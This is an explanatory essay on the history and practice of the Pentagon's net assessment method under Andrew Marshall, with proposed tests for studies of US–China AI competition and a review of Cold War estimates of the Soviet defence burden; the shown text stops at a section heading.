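# Net Assessment and the US–China Competition in AI

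## What net assessment is and where it came from

Net assessment is a way of judging a long rivalry between states by studying both sides together. Analysts use it to judge how one side compares with the other and which way the balance is moving. A small Pentagon office, the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), developed the method during the Cold War to follow the military competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, ran the office from 1973 to 2015. The Pentagon closed it in March 2025 and restored it later that year with a smaller budget. The same two questions now come up about the United States and China in artificial intelligence, where a figure for one country's chips or models means little without the other country's figure for comparison.

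### Three definitions and the word "net"

Eliot Cohen, a military assistant to the office's director in the 1980s, called net assessment "the appraisal of military balances". Stephen Rosen, a civilian assistant there, called it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". Skypek (2010) quotes both definitions in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* and thinks they capture the essentials, but he offers a fuller one, defining net assessment as a multidisciplinary approach to long political and military competitions that is "comparative, diagnostic, and forward-looking".

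The three definitions differ more than they first appear to. Cohen's could be read as a judgment about two armies at a single point in time. Rosen's concerns interaction, so one side's actions matter partly because of how the other side responds. It also covers establishments, which include the services and ministries that decide what to buy, and peacetime, when most of a long rivalry takes place. Skypek's adds the future and limits the assessment to a diagnosis, without policy recommendations. All three need to be broadened somewhat to fit a rivalry in which private companies do most of the development.

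Skypek also writes that net assessors treat relations between states as inherently competitive rather than inherently cooperative. This is an assumption, and a reader may want to dispute it. An analyst who believes that two rivals share some interest, such as avoiding accidents, has to draw that belief from outside net assessment.

*Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) explains the word "net" as a term from accounting. A business subtracts its costs from its revenue to get its net profit, and the owner needs both figures to know whether the business makes money. Similarly, an analyst has to consider Blue (defence shorthand for one's own side) and Red (the rival) together before drawing a conclusion about either. The analogy is limited because costs and revenue are both measured in dollars, while a fleet of submarines and the other side's skill at hunting them have no common unit. Weighing one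 side against the other is therefore mostly a matter of judgement.

Bracken argues that governments can fail to do this because large organisations break big problems into pieces and often fail to put the pieces back together. In the United States, the intelligence agencies study Red, the armed services know Blue, and each guards its information. He gives an example from the 1950s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were estimating the Soviet nuclear threat. The Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that not many could have reached the United States without engine failure over the Arctic. Only a few intelligence officials knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. RAND's studies therefore overstated Soviet striking power, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect it. Bracken thinks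 the error distorted American ideas about how much risk the country could run.

A net assessment differs from a threat assessment, which studies only the rival, and from a count of forces, even one that covers both sides. In a 1966 RAND paper that Skypek quotes, Marshall argued that one can estimate a country's military power only relative to another country's, and that equal forces do not guarantee a stalemate. His example was the German attack on the French and British armies in 1940. The Germans had no overall advantage in numbers but won quickly because they had worked out new ways of using their forces, which a count of tanks and divisions would not have shown.

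### From Eisenhower's subcommittee to Nixon's group

The first American body to do something like net assessment was a subcommittee of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Skypek credits Dwight Eisenhower with founding it, but the first directive Skypek cites is dated 19 January 1953, the day before Eisenhower took office. The subcommittee therefore began under Truman, and Eisenhower kept it. It started as the Special Evaluation Subcommittee, changed its name in 1954, and became permanent in 1955 as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, headed by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

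Each year the subcommittee studied what a nuclear war between the two countries would look like, usually no more than two years ahead. After its January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary of "practically total economic collapse", a federal government wiped out, and some 65 percent of the population needing medical care, in most cases with no chance of getting it. Marshall later judged that these studies considerably influenced how senior officials saw the strategic balance. The studies were fully "net" because they set the forces of both sides against each other. But they covered only one kind of war over a very short horizon, and left out the long peacetime competition that Marshall's office would later study.

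In December 1964, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara asked for the subcommittee to be abolished, and the White House ended it in March 1965. McNamara thought it duplicated work by the Joint Chiefs and his own office, and that its last report was a poor basis for planning. Skypek considers the timing unfortunate. By his account, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in force since October 1963, greatly impaired American monitoring of Soviet nuclear work through air sampling. Analysts came to depend on technical extrapolation just when nobody had the job of comparing the two sides.

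By the start of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1969, officials were unhappy with what they knew about Soviet weapons. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, set up an Office of Net Technical Assessment under Fred Wikner to compare American and Soviet weapon systems. This work was narrower than net assessment, because a net technical assessment shows where two countries stand in a given technology but not how much that matters for the rivalry as a whole.

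Nixon revived the wider job on 5 November 1971, when he signed a memorandum, *Organization and Management of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Community* (1971), that mostly concerns budgets, committees and the powers of the Director of Central Intelligence. He wanted better intelligence partly because Soviet strength was growing "where previously U.S. superiority was unquestioned". Late in the document, "as a related matter", he ordered the creation of a Net Assessment Group within the NSC staff. It was to review all intelligence products and produce net assessments of American capabilities against those of foreign governments that threatened US security. Marshall left RAND in 1972 to lead the group.

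### The stalled start and NSSM 178

For more than a year the group produced no national net assessment because officials disagreed over who should be responsible for it. Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, wanted net assessment inside the Pentagon. *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), from the files of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, contains a chronology that Marshall drew up for him. In August 1972 Marshall's group proposed a study of how efficiently the two military establishments turned resources into forces. Laird objected to having an interdepartmental group do the study, and to doing it at all before a well-understood method existed. In October Kissinger agreed to a milder plan that would begin by defining the process, but he preferred to wait until after the presidential election, and more months passed.

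On 7 March 1973 Marshall, plainly impatient, set out five options for Kissinger. The options ranged from issuing the original order, which would almost certainly mean a confrontation with the Pentagon, to giving up. Marshall recommended a quiet approach to Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor. He thought the definitional study, in which a committee of departments would discuss how to do net assessment, was unlikely to produce much of value. He wrote that its use was as "a ploy to get the major players materially involved".

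Three weeks later, on 29 March 1973, Kissinger signed something very close to that ploy. In *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973), usually shortened to NSSM 178, he told the State Department, the Pentagon and the Director of Central Intelligence that the president wanted a series of national net assessments. As a first step, an ad hoc group under Marshall had until 15 May to define the process and the range of topics, discuss suitable methods, and settle who would report to whom. The memorandum is an odd founding document. It is a page of procedure, and Marshall, its chief beneficiary, had expected little from it, but it required him to write down what the method was for.

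### Marshall's four questions

He did this in a memorandum, *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, which later writers treat as the charter of the field. He reduced the task to four questions that a president's staff should be able to answer: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is if so, whether it is getting worse or better, and what the underlying causes are.

The date of this text is uncertain. Skypek gives 10 April 1973, twelve days after NSSM 178. Elsewhere, a memorandum with nearly the same title and the same four questions is dated 26 April 1972, and Skypek introduces one passage from the 1973 document with the words "In 1972, Marshall believed". Marshall probably wrote the paper in 1972, soon after joining the government, and revised it for the ad hoc group a year later, which would make both dates right. If so, he had the questions ready well before anyone ordered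 him to define the method.

The order of the questions matters. The first two separate real gaps from apparent ones, and large gaps from small ones. The third requires the analyst to look across years. Bracken gives the example of China's missiles facing Taiwan, which grew from almost none in the mid-1980s to more than 800 by 2006. The change in any single year was small, so someone comparing one year with the last would have correctly reported that not much had happened. The fourth question is the hardest, and the other answers depend on it, because an analyst who doesn't know the cause of a trend has no good way to judge whether it will continue.

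Marshall deliberately left out a fifth question, what to do about it. Net assessors were to diagnose problems and opportunities and leave the choice of action to officials. The ad hoc group agreed. According to the editors' notes to Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, its report made "diagnosis" the primary role of the work. One advantage is that an analyst with no programme to promote has less reason to slant the findings. The separation is incomplete, however, because deciding what counts as a problem involves a view of what the country should want.

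Admiral Thomas Moorer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed. In a memorandum of 31 May 1973, which Skypek summarises, he objected that the concept was still ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters, which belonged to the Joint Chiefs. He was largely right on the first point. Marshall himself had said that the methods for a good net assessment did not yet exist, and that the most productive resource would be "sustained hard intellectual effort".

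Moorer's second point is harder to settle. Cohen later defended civilian leadership, arguing that officers change posts every two or three years, that civilians find it easier to keep a policymaker's perspective, and that officers tend to see themselves as apolitical experts and avoid awkward political questions. The old Net Evaluation Subcommittee, led by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had also been close to what Moorer wanted, and it did not last. Still, the armed services hold most of the information about Blue, and Cohen observed that they are reluctant to give a civilian office material critical of American capabilities. A civilian assessor who loses their cooperation may therefore end up with little more than a threat assessment.

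Only Moorer dissented. William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, supported the plan but asked for a clearer mission that would not duplicate existing work. The same complaint had helped end the subcommittee in 1965. Nixon approved the group's recommendations in June.

### The move to the Pentagon

The first assignment came on 1 September, when Kissinger (1973), in *National Security Study Memorandum 186*, ordered a comparison of what it cost each country to produce, maintain and operate comparable military forces, along with the trends and each side's advantages. The full assessment would cover all forces over a long period, and the first part, on ground forces, was due in two months. Kissinger gave the work to the Defense Department, with Marshall's group as consultants.

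James Schlesinger, a close friend of Marshall's from RAND, had by then become Secretary of Defense. In June Marshall had written that net assessment needed a "focal point" in the secretary's immediate office, or it might get caught in bureaucratic turf disputes. Schlesinger created one, and on 18 October 1973 Marshall became its director. In late November the power to commission net assessments passed from the White House to the Secretary of Defense.

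Sources disagree about when ONA began. A Pentagon directive of 6 December 1971 established the position of Director of Net Assessment, and Skypek dates the office from it. Air & Space Forces Magazine says Marshall created the office in 1973 at Schlesinger's direction. Laird had set up the post on paper a month after Nixon created the rival group at the NSC, but never gave it a permanent director. Marshall judged in March 1973 that the effort serving Laird "never really produced anything". The office therefore has a legal basis from 1971 but became a working body only in October 1973, which is the more useful date.

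### The AI competition in brief

The main American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance. All build large models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Training and running these models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of the best chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, under rules known as chip export controls. Some developers keep their models private and sell access to them. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers set during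 training. Anyone in either country with suitable hardware can then run the model, which is called an open-weight model. Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across firms, government and the armed forces, and a country can be strong in it without building the best models.

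## How a net assessment is made

Net assessment has no manual, and Marshall did not want one. Watts (2017), who served two tours in ONA, recalls in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* that Marshall compared doing an assessment to writing a doctoral dissertation. Marshall expected his staff to find something new and to work out how on their own, which frustrated many of them. His memoranda and his colleagues' accounts still agree on most of the steps.

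### Choosing the balance

The assessor first decides what to compare. Skypek divides assessments into regional ones, such as the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe, and functional ones, which cover one kind of force, such as nuclear weapons or navies. According to Watts, by the late 1970s ONA also kept a "military investment" balance, which compared the two economies and the burden of military spending on the Soviet one. This balance fits neither category well, since it concerns the resources behind all the other balances.

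The result of a net assessment can depend on what the assessor includes. For example, in *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*, Marshall (1974) gave Rear Admiral Harry Train nine pages of comments on the Navy's own assessment of how it stood against the Soviet fleet. He agreed with the general message but disliked the idea of a "War at Sea", which he suspected was an artefact of how analysts had worked in the 1960s. They had let only navies respond to naval threats, so their studies did not consider bombing ports. This made the threat look as large as possible and put the whole burden of meeting it on the US Navy.

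The choice of scenario also changed what the Navy seemed to need. In a War at Sea, the American fleet tended to win the surface battles but lose ships to submarines, so the analysis favoured buying more anti-submarine forces. Marshall thought other wars were politically more plausible: a short war in Europe, a clash in the eastern Mediterranean, or a limited war in the Persian Gulf. Anti-submarine forces would not help much in those wars, and the Navy would want more numerous and flexible offensive forces. Counting ships also missed part of the naval balance because, as Marshall noted, Air Force fighters in Iceland and Norway could shoot down Soviet bombers before they got near American ships.

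The assessor also has to ask what each side is trying to do. Marshall doubted that equality with the Soviet navy would be enough, because the United States needed to keep sea lanes open and land forces overseas, while the Soviets only needed to disrupt those operations.

### Gathering the data

Marshall's 1972 definition, which Watts reprints, calls for collecting information on both sides' weapons, forces and policies, but also on their doctrine, training, logistics, how their equipment performs in different environments, and how their design and procurement habits affect cost and delay. Much of this is hard to get, partly because the armed services guard it. Skypek also notes that Rosen found much of the Pentagon's data imprecise or out of date, though he adds that much useful material is public.

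The two sides' figures may not be comparable. The Navy's charts, for example, compared American aircraft carriers with Soviet missile ships one for one and left out submarines with torpedoes. Marshall suggested measuring both sides by the tons of ordnance they could deliver, plotted against distance from the ships or aircraft that launched it. The curve for missiles would drop sharply at their maximum range, while the curve for carrier aircraft would slope more gently, because a plane can fly further if it carries less. He wasn't sure this would work, but thought it was worth drawing the curves to see.

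He also checked the Navy's claim that the Soviets could outbuild the United States. Even from 1968 to 1972, a poor stretch for American shipbuilding, the US Navy took delivery of 1,513,000 tons of warships and auxiliaries, compared with 511,000 for the Soviet navy. An assessor should probably expect such errors from any organisation describing its own needs.

Germany's victory in 1940 showed that even a careful count of forces doesn't measure power. *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) gives that example and also singles out an attempt to map how far the United States and China could each supply a fixed number of units over Asia's existing roads, railways and ports. The line where the two were equal lay well inside the continent, even near India's northern border, which contradicted a common view of the time. Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive. If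 A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, A may still not be stronger than C. If he was right, no single ranking of countries can be correct for every pair.

### The four pillars

Skypek takes four pillars of the analysis from Cohen: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He explains them with two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange.

Suppose Green buys combat aircraft for ten years but can't afford precision munitions for them. Its economy then grows quickly, it buys the munitions, and it can suddenly hit targets that Orange has no comparable means of hitting. This would surprise an analyst who looked only at Green's weapons, but one who had followed the long-term trends in both its aircraft and its national income would have had a fair chance of predicting it.

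Doctrine is how a force intends to fight. The assessor would read Green's air doctrine for signs of a move from defence to attack. This needs care, because forces can change out of step with written doctrine. Marshall found that Soviet military journals published few new ideas under Stalin, yet in those years Moscow started its atomic weapons and missile programmes and gave air defence a much larger role. After Stalin's death, the journals published much more debate, but the forces changed very little.

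Green now leads in the air and Orange still leads on land and at sea, and these asymmetries affect how each would prepare for a war. Skypek uses "asymmetry" to mean an area of advantage, while Bracken uses it for any difference between competitors. Bracken's usage suits assessors better, because they often notice a difference before they know whom it favours.

For the last pillar, the assessor extends the trends into several plausible futures, which Skypek sets twenty to twenty-five years out, and asks how the balance would look in each. Here the assessor can test a hunch, for example about how much Green's new munitions matter.

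### What the finished document contains

Skypek also offers a two-part outline, with the first part on the context of the competition and the second on the balance. He gives only headings, so the contents described below are based on his discussion of the pillars.

| Heading | What the assessor would put there |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Trends in the balance | Comparable figures for both sides over many years, with reasons for the changes |
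| 1.2 Doctrinal asymmetries | How each side intends to use its forces, and where the two differ |
| 1.3 Analysis of perceptions | How each side judges the balance, and by what measures |
| 1.4 Scenarios | Several plausible futures and conflicts in which to compare the two |
| 2.1 Strategic asymmetries | Lasting differences, and whom they help in which circumstances |
| 2.2 Environmental opportunities | Changes in the wider world that one side could use |
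| 2.3 Third parties and alliances | What other states could add, withhold or block |
| 2.4 Issues for further exploration | Questions that the assessor couldn't settle |

The order within each part is up to the assessor. Marshall's format, from a 1976 memorandum that Watts describes, had four parts. The first was the basic assessment, which covered how to think about the competition and whether the American position was getting better or worse. The second covered trends and asymmetries, and the third covered the main uncertainties. The fourth presented two or three emerging problems or opportunities, early enough for the Secretary of Defense to act on them. Skypek instead puts uncertainty under a single heading at the end. Marshall's arrangement seems safer, because a reader who sees a confident balance first may never get to the doubts.

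### Bracken's six perspectives

Bracken describes net assessment as a practice, like managing a business, that depends on six ways of looking at a problem. Each involves skills that a person can improve.

Bracken begins with the interaction between rivals. Any attempt to anticipate an opponent involves this, but he stresses that large organisations shape it. A side's next move may come from a department's routine rather than a plan its leaders approved. Missing information also affects the interaction. RAND did not know about the Soviet bombers' engine trouble, so the American side was reacting to a picture of Soviet forces based on its own incomplete files.

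Next, Bracken asks the analyst to choose a time span deliberately. Washington mostly thinks in news cycles or presidential administrations, and the build-up of missiles facing Taiwan was too slow to show up in either. Reputations can take even longer to change. Bracken cites the journalist John Gunther, who interviewed leaders across Asia and in the West in the summer of 1941 and wrote that "as everyone knows, Britain is the strongest military power in Asia". Within months Britain was a distant third behind the United States and Japan.

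Bracken's third perspective is that a little thought about a neglected question can be worth more than another study of a familiar one. In the 1970s he heard Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute tell a Pentagon audience that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official objected, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days, which was more than the whole department had done. Their conclusions could still have been wrong, but nobody had another estimate to compare them with. Bracken suggests making a habit of asking, "Where will current trends in my organization lead if nothing is done?"

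The fourth is bureaucratic behaviour. Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous designers got more than their share of defence money, so many Soviet weapons reflected a bureau's standing rather than a plan to exploit American weaknesses. Analysts who looked for such a plan misread Soviet strategy. Marshall had made a similar point in 1966 about a Soviet tank marshal who argued against relying on rockets. Western readers took this as his personal view of modern war, but he was probably speaking for the Tank Forces and their budget. Marshall also borrowed three findings from studies of business firms. Leaders choose from the few options that lower levels send them. Organisations arrange their work to avoid uncertainty. They also draw general rules, often wrong ones, from a single very good or very bad experience.

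Bracken uses General Motors to explain asymmetries. In the 1970s GM watched the competitors that most resembled it, Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology, hired from the same labour markets and bought the same steel. It gave too little attention to Toyota and Nissan, which handled inventory and production in a fundamentally different way, and it lost market share for thirty years.

Finally, Bracken holds that a strategy's aims, organisation, people and technology need to fit together. An aim such as a "strong military second to none" is hard to disagree with, but it leaves out who gets what and whether a given ally is a help or a burden. He adds that head-to-head rivalry is only one force in a competition, and that access to energy or influence over a region may matter as much.

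Bracken's perspectives and Skypek's pillars both include trends and asymmetries. Skypek's list is closer to a table of contents, and it omits behaviour inside governments. Bracken makes that behaviour central, but treats scenarios as a tool, along with war games, trend analysis and considered judgement.

### How a war game tests a hypothesis

A basic war game has three teams. Blue and Red play the rivals, and Control acts as a neutral referee. The contest may be military, political or economic.

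Suppose an assessor believes that Orange will answer Green's precision munitions by buying air defences. The assessor writes a starting situation and gives each team its aims, forces and budget. Green moves, Orange replies, Control decides what happened, and the teams play another round. If the Orange players ignore air defence and buy long-range artillery to hit Green's airfields, the hypothesis has failed at least once. The assessor must then find out whether the players were careless or had noticed something the assessor missed.

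The game also works against mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as you do. An analyst working alone on Green's plans can easily imagine Orange's choices from Green's point of view. A Red team has to adopt Orange's goals and judge Green's moves from Orange's side. Skypek cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on a related mistake, in which leaders assume that a rival has understood their signals as intended and interpret silence as a refusal.

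The protection depends on how good the Red players are. RAND ran a planning game called SAFE in which teams designed Soviet and American forces over many years, under budget rules meant to keep the designs realistic. According to Marshall, the players designed forces that were too efficient. They pursued a single set of aims, dropped obsolete weapons quickly, and spent more on research and new equipment, and less on staff and upkeep, than any real military did. They avoided one kind of mirror-imaging but introduced another, because they let both governments make decisions as freely as a small group of clever people could.

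Marshall read the Navy's paper eight years later and was sceptical for a different reason. Large naval games usually ignored what allies and the other American services could contribute, and these omissions partly determined the results. A handful of games also cannot show how likely an outcome is. Games are better as a source of ideas to examine by other means, and ONA used them this way after the Cold War. In a review that ONA commissioned, Blackwell searched its 1990s games and workshops on new forms of warfare for concepts worth testing in military experiments.

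### Other kinds of analysis

A threat assessment becomes a net assessment when it includes an evaluation of Blue, one's own side. In his review of *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, Hoffman writes that the word "net" calls for "equally hard-nosed evaluations of our own strengths and weaknesses". This is difficult because few institutions like to commission such evaluations.

Systems analysis, the Pentagon's main method under McNamara, compares ways of reaching a goal. The analyst specifies several possible conflicts, works out how alternative American forces would do in each against a likely enemy, and looks for the force that does best for its cost. Some forces do better in one conflict and worse in another, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each conflict. The calculation also needs a well-defined problem, with a known goal and known options, and most questions don't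 reach a net assessor in that form.

Bracken, who has a doctorate in operations research, reports that game theory never proved very useful in net assessment, although it seems more closely related because it studies choices that depend on what others choose. A simple game has two players, each with settled preferences and a list of moves. If Red is really a set of quarrelling departments, the analyst has to guess its preferences, and the solution follows from that guess.

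The history of one famous formula gives a sense of what can go wrong. In 1914 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed that in a fight with modern firearms each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If Blue has $B$ soldiers of effectiveness $\beta$, and Red has $R$ soldiers of effectiveness $\rho$, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\rho R, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\beta B$$

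Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $\beta B^2 - \rho R^2$ stays constant during the battle. The two sides are therefore evenly matched when

$$\beta B^2 = \rho R^2$$

Under Lanchester's square law, doubling a force's numbers helps as much as making each soldier four times as effective. In Watts's example, 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 500 equally effective Red soldiers. Blue destroys Red and loses only about 145 soldiers. It could then destroy a second Red force of 500, which is why an army that splits up risks defeat.

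Lanchester's mathematics is correct, and a 1954 study found that it fitted the battle of Iwo Jima reasonably well. But he assumed that both sides commit everything at the start, that neither brings up reinforcements, and that casualties decide the result. In 1987 Robert McQuie checked the last assumption against 80 defeats from the Second World War and the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half of the failed attacks ended before the attacker had lost 4 percent of its force, and half of the failed defences before the defender had lost 8 percent. Of the 52 defeats whose most likely cause he could identify, 64 percent were due to enemy manoeuvre, such as encirclement or surprise, and 12 percent to losses from enemy fire. A more precise Lanchester model would have estimated casualties better, but casualties seldom decided these battles.

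Watts argues that there is no general rule for choosing what to measure. He thinks situation awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft, best explains who wins in air combat, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to quantify it. Bracken advises analysts to "model simple and think complex" by using a few plain figures and trends and spending their effort on working out what these mean.

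There is still a good case for formal methods, and Marshall himself made part of it. In his 1966 paper he called cost-effectiveness studies the most developed existing estimates of military power. He also credited them with breaking planners' habit of copying their opponents, such as answering a rival's new bombers with more bombers instead of better air defences. Systems analysts made this copying harder to defend by asking how a force would perform in a fight, which is much the same question net assessors ask. A simple calculation can also be enough. Bracken describes a two-hour study of fighter losses in 1940 that, by his account, led London to evacuate its army from France instead of reinforcing it.

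ONA also used numbers. Its 1978 assessment of Europe used weighted scores for ground forces, in which the Warsaw Pact's lead over NATO grew from 1.5:1 in 1965 to 1.85:1 in 1977. Some of the old objections to modelling may also be out of date. *Net Assessment: Overview and Resources*, Spevacek's guide for the US Agency for International Development, summarises a 2017 paper in which A. B. Frank argues that agent-based models could bring rigour to the same problems that once drove net assessors away from mathematics. These models simulate many separate actors that follow their own rules, adapt, and have limited information.

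The strongest argument for a formal model is that a critic can find the assumption that produced the answer, change it and run the model again. A reader who distrusts an experienced assessor's judgement can do little except ask for another assessor. This is a weakness of net assessment, and it is worse when the assessment is secret. It is probably sensible to use models for the parts of a problem that have a clear structure, and to write down the judgements that connect those parts.

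### Seven tests

Practitioners have written several lists of what a net assessment should do. Spevacek gives seven principles, along with five steps from P. A. Karber that begin with collecting comparable data and end with projecting how a favourable balance could produce a political result. That last step comes close to making strategy, which Marshall wanted to leave to officials. The seven tests below are a new synthesis for public studies of the AI competition. They are based on practitioners' writings, but no practitioner has endorsed them. Spevacek also calls for attention to allies and other rivals, which belongs here under asymmetries and scenarios, and to each side's efficiency, which belongs under organisations.

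1. Both sides in one account, own weaknesses included. A study passes if it applies the same measures and the same scepticism to Blue and Red, and reports at least one serious Blue weakness that its sponsors would rather not hear about. Two separate country chapters fail unless the author brings them together in a judgement.

2. Interaction. Marshall's naval memorandum supplies the question. One of the Navy's charts showed a dramatic American recovery once a new anti-ship missile, Harpoon, entered service. He asked, "Are the Soviets going to stand still and let this happen to them?" To pass, a study has to follow at least one move through the other side's likely reply to its effect on the balance. A remark that the rival "may respond" isn't enough.

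3. Asymmetries. The author identifies differences in kind, such as different aims or ways of working, and explains whom each one helps and under what conditions. A list of amounts, with one country ahead on each line, fails however long it is.

4. Long trends. A pass requires comparable figures for both sides over a period long enough for small changes to add up, and a cause that would explain why the trend should continue or stop. Skypek's twenty-five years would be too strict for a technology as young as frontier AI models. Chip manufacturing, electricity supply and the training of scientists move more slowly, and there a study can fairly be held to a decade or more.

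5. How organisations really behave. The author explains some important choices on each side by who made them, with what budget, habits and rivals inside the system. A useful check is whether this leads to a different forecast from the one that a single rational planner would suggest. Marshall thought that a country's current forces and programmes settle its posture for only about four or five years, and that any forecast beyond that depends on understanding its organisations.

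6. An outcome tested in scenarios. "Ahead" has to mean ahead for some purpose. A study passes if it describes more than one specific situation, states what each side wants in it, and works out who would be likely to get it. The author should also report whether the answer changes from one situation to another. A formal war game is welcome but not necessary.

7. Diagnosis before advocacy. Defence Connect's *What would the Pentagon's Yoda have said about the Defence Strategic Review* explains the danger: so much of an assessment is expert judgement that someone who favours a particular weapon or strategy could bend it to fit. A study passes if its findings would still stand with the recommendations removed, and if a reader who wanted a different policy could use them. This is looser than Marshall's rule, which kept recommendations out, but his own office worked near the line. Krepinevich (1992),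 in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a well-known ONA assessment, ends with four "strategic management issues" for the reader to consider. In a foreword to the later edition from CSBA, a Washington research institute, Marshall put such issues as questions, among them how to foster innovation, and added possible answers in brackets after the word "perhaps".

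## What the method found in the Cold War, and how far to trust it

A study could pass all seven tests and still reach the wrong answer. The Cold War is the best place to check ONA's answers, because the Soviet Union has collapsed and some of its records are now available. Only a few of ONA's judgements are public enough to trace from the original question to the later evidence, and that evidence is usually less conclusive than one would hope.

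### The Soviet defence burden

In the early 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that defence took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet gross national product (GNP). Marshall thought the share was much higher. In September 1975 he explained why in a letter and paper to Richard Kaufman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, and put the likely range at 10 to 20 percent (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). The share mattered for judging how long each side could keep up the competition and which would feel the strain first.

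The published Soviet defence budget was useless for this purpose, so the CIA built its own figure from the bottom up. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, describes the procedure. Analysts estimated the quantities of weapons, troops and supplies, worked out what each would cost in dollars, and converted the dollars into rubles where they had no ruble price. If $q_i$ is the quantity of an item, $p_i$ its dollar price, $r_i$ the number of rubles per dollar for that kind of item, and $Y$ Soviet GNP in rubles, the share of output spent on defence is

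$$b = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, p_i\, q_i}{Y}$$

The weak point in the calculation was $r_i$. The CIA assumed that Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient, so it gave their products a low ratio. If the true ratios were twice as high, the burden would double with no change in Soviet forces. The result also depended on which country's prices were used. In its essay *Many Burdens of Defense*, the CIA noted that Soviet defence came to about 8 percent of GNP in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. Marshall insisted that only a country's own relative prices could show what it was giving up.

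Marshall had some evidence that the ratios were wrong. The CIA had recently worked out from Soviet publications on shipping costs that the basic structure of major warships, without weapons and electronics, cost more than twice as many rubles as it had estimated. Marshall also listed costs that prices didn't show. The military took the best scientists. Factories that made both civilian and military goods reportedly allocated overheads in proportion to labour costs, which made arms look cheaper than they were. Between 75,000 and 100,000 instructors who were not covered by the defence budget prepared young people for military service. Forces in the Soviet Far East cost perhaps 50% more than similar forces elsewhere. He thought even a correct percentage would only be a start, because the competition depended on how heavy the burden felt to Soviet leaders and what else they wanted to do with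 the money.

In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 percent. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, reports that about 90 percent of the increase in the ruble figures came from a better understanding of prices and costs. The Soviet forces were no larger than the CIA had thought, but they were much more expensive for the Soviet economy to support. The revision shows what a net assessment can add to a threat assessment. It gave analysts little reason to change their view of the danger from Soviet tanks, but it showed that the Soviet Union was a less efficient long-term rival than it had looked.

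Marshall deserves part of the credit, though less than the dates suggest. He wrote in his own paper that the CIA had already lost confidence in the low figure, and that the intelligence agencies were examining new information that put total Soviet spending at about double their estimates. He drew the right implication early, but from evidence that others had found. His range was also wide enough to include most of the figures proposed later.

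Official estimates of the share of Soviet output spent on defence kept rising. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covers 1967 to 1977, puts it at an almost constant 11 to 13 percent, depending on the definition of defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that in 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency agreed on 15 to 17 percent for the early 1980s, compared with an American share of 6.7 percent that year.

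Harrison's comparison of estimates for 1980 shows that the end of the Soviet Union did not settle the matter.

| Estimate for 1980 | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 2.8% |
| Soviet budget on the basis disclosed in 1989 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 13.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 15.5–17.3% |
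| Konoplev report, adjusted by Harrison | 22.3–24.6% |

The last row comes from a photocopied Soviet document, dated January 1981, that reached the economist Peter Wiles unsolicited in the early 1990s. Harrison thinks it may well be genuine but can't confirm it, and some of the contents are odd. For instance, the main categories of spending take suspiciously round shares of the total, such as 40, 25 and 10 percent. The figure of about 8 percent, at the other end, probably leaves out a good deal, though it seems to vindicate the CIA's original estimate. After talking to Soviet statisticians and former defence managers in 1990 and 1991, Steinberg concluded that the weapons officially bought for 34.2 billion rubles in 1988 had cost the economy 78.9 billion, including subsidies to arms makers and their suppliers. Marshall had suspected this kind of hidden cost in 1975.

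Harrison concludes, "We know it was large but we do not know how large." Marshall's criticism of the CIA's reasoning has held up better than any single estimate, including his own range.

The CIA and ONA also shared a later mistake. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing after about 1975, but the CIA kept predicting that total defence spending would rise by 4 to 5 percent a year. It found the error in 1982 and announced it in 1983. Its own senior officials and the Pentagon strongly resisted the correction because President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating. ONA had no independent data series that could have revealed the mistake. Marshall told the CIA in 1991 that its estimates had been the major foundation of his office's work on the military investment balance.

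*Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) reopens the debate over whether Western experts missed the coming collapse of the whole Soviet economy, and questions the usual view that they did. Noren's evidence gives some support to those doubts. CIA analysts had reported slowing growth since the 1960s, and by 1982 they expected less than 2 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

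### American bombers and Soviet air defence
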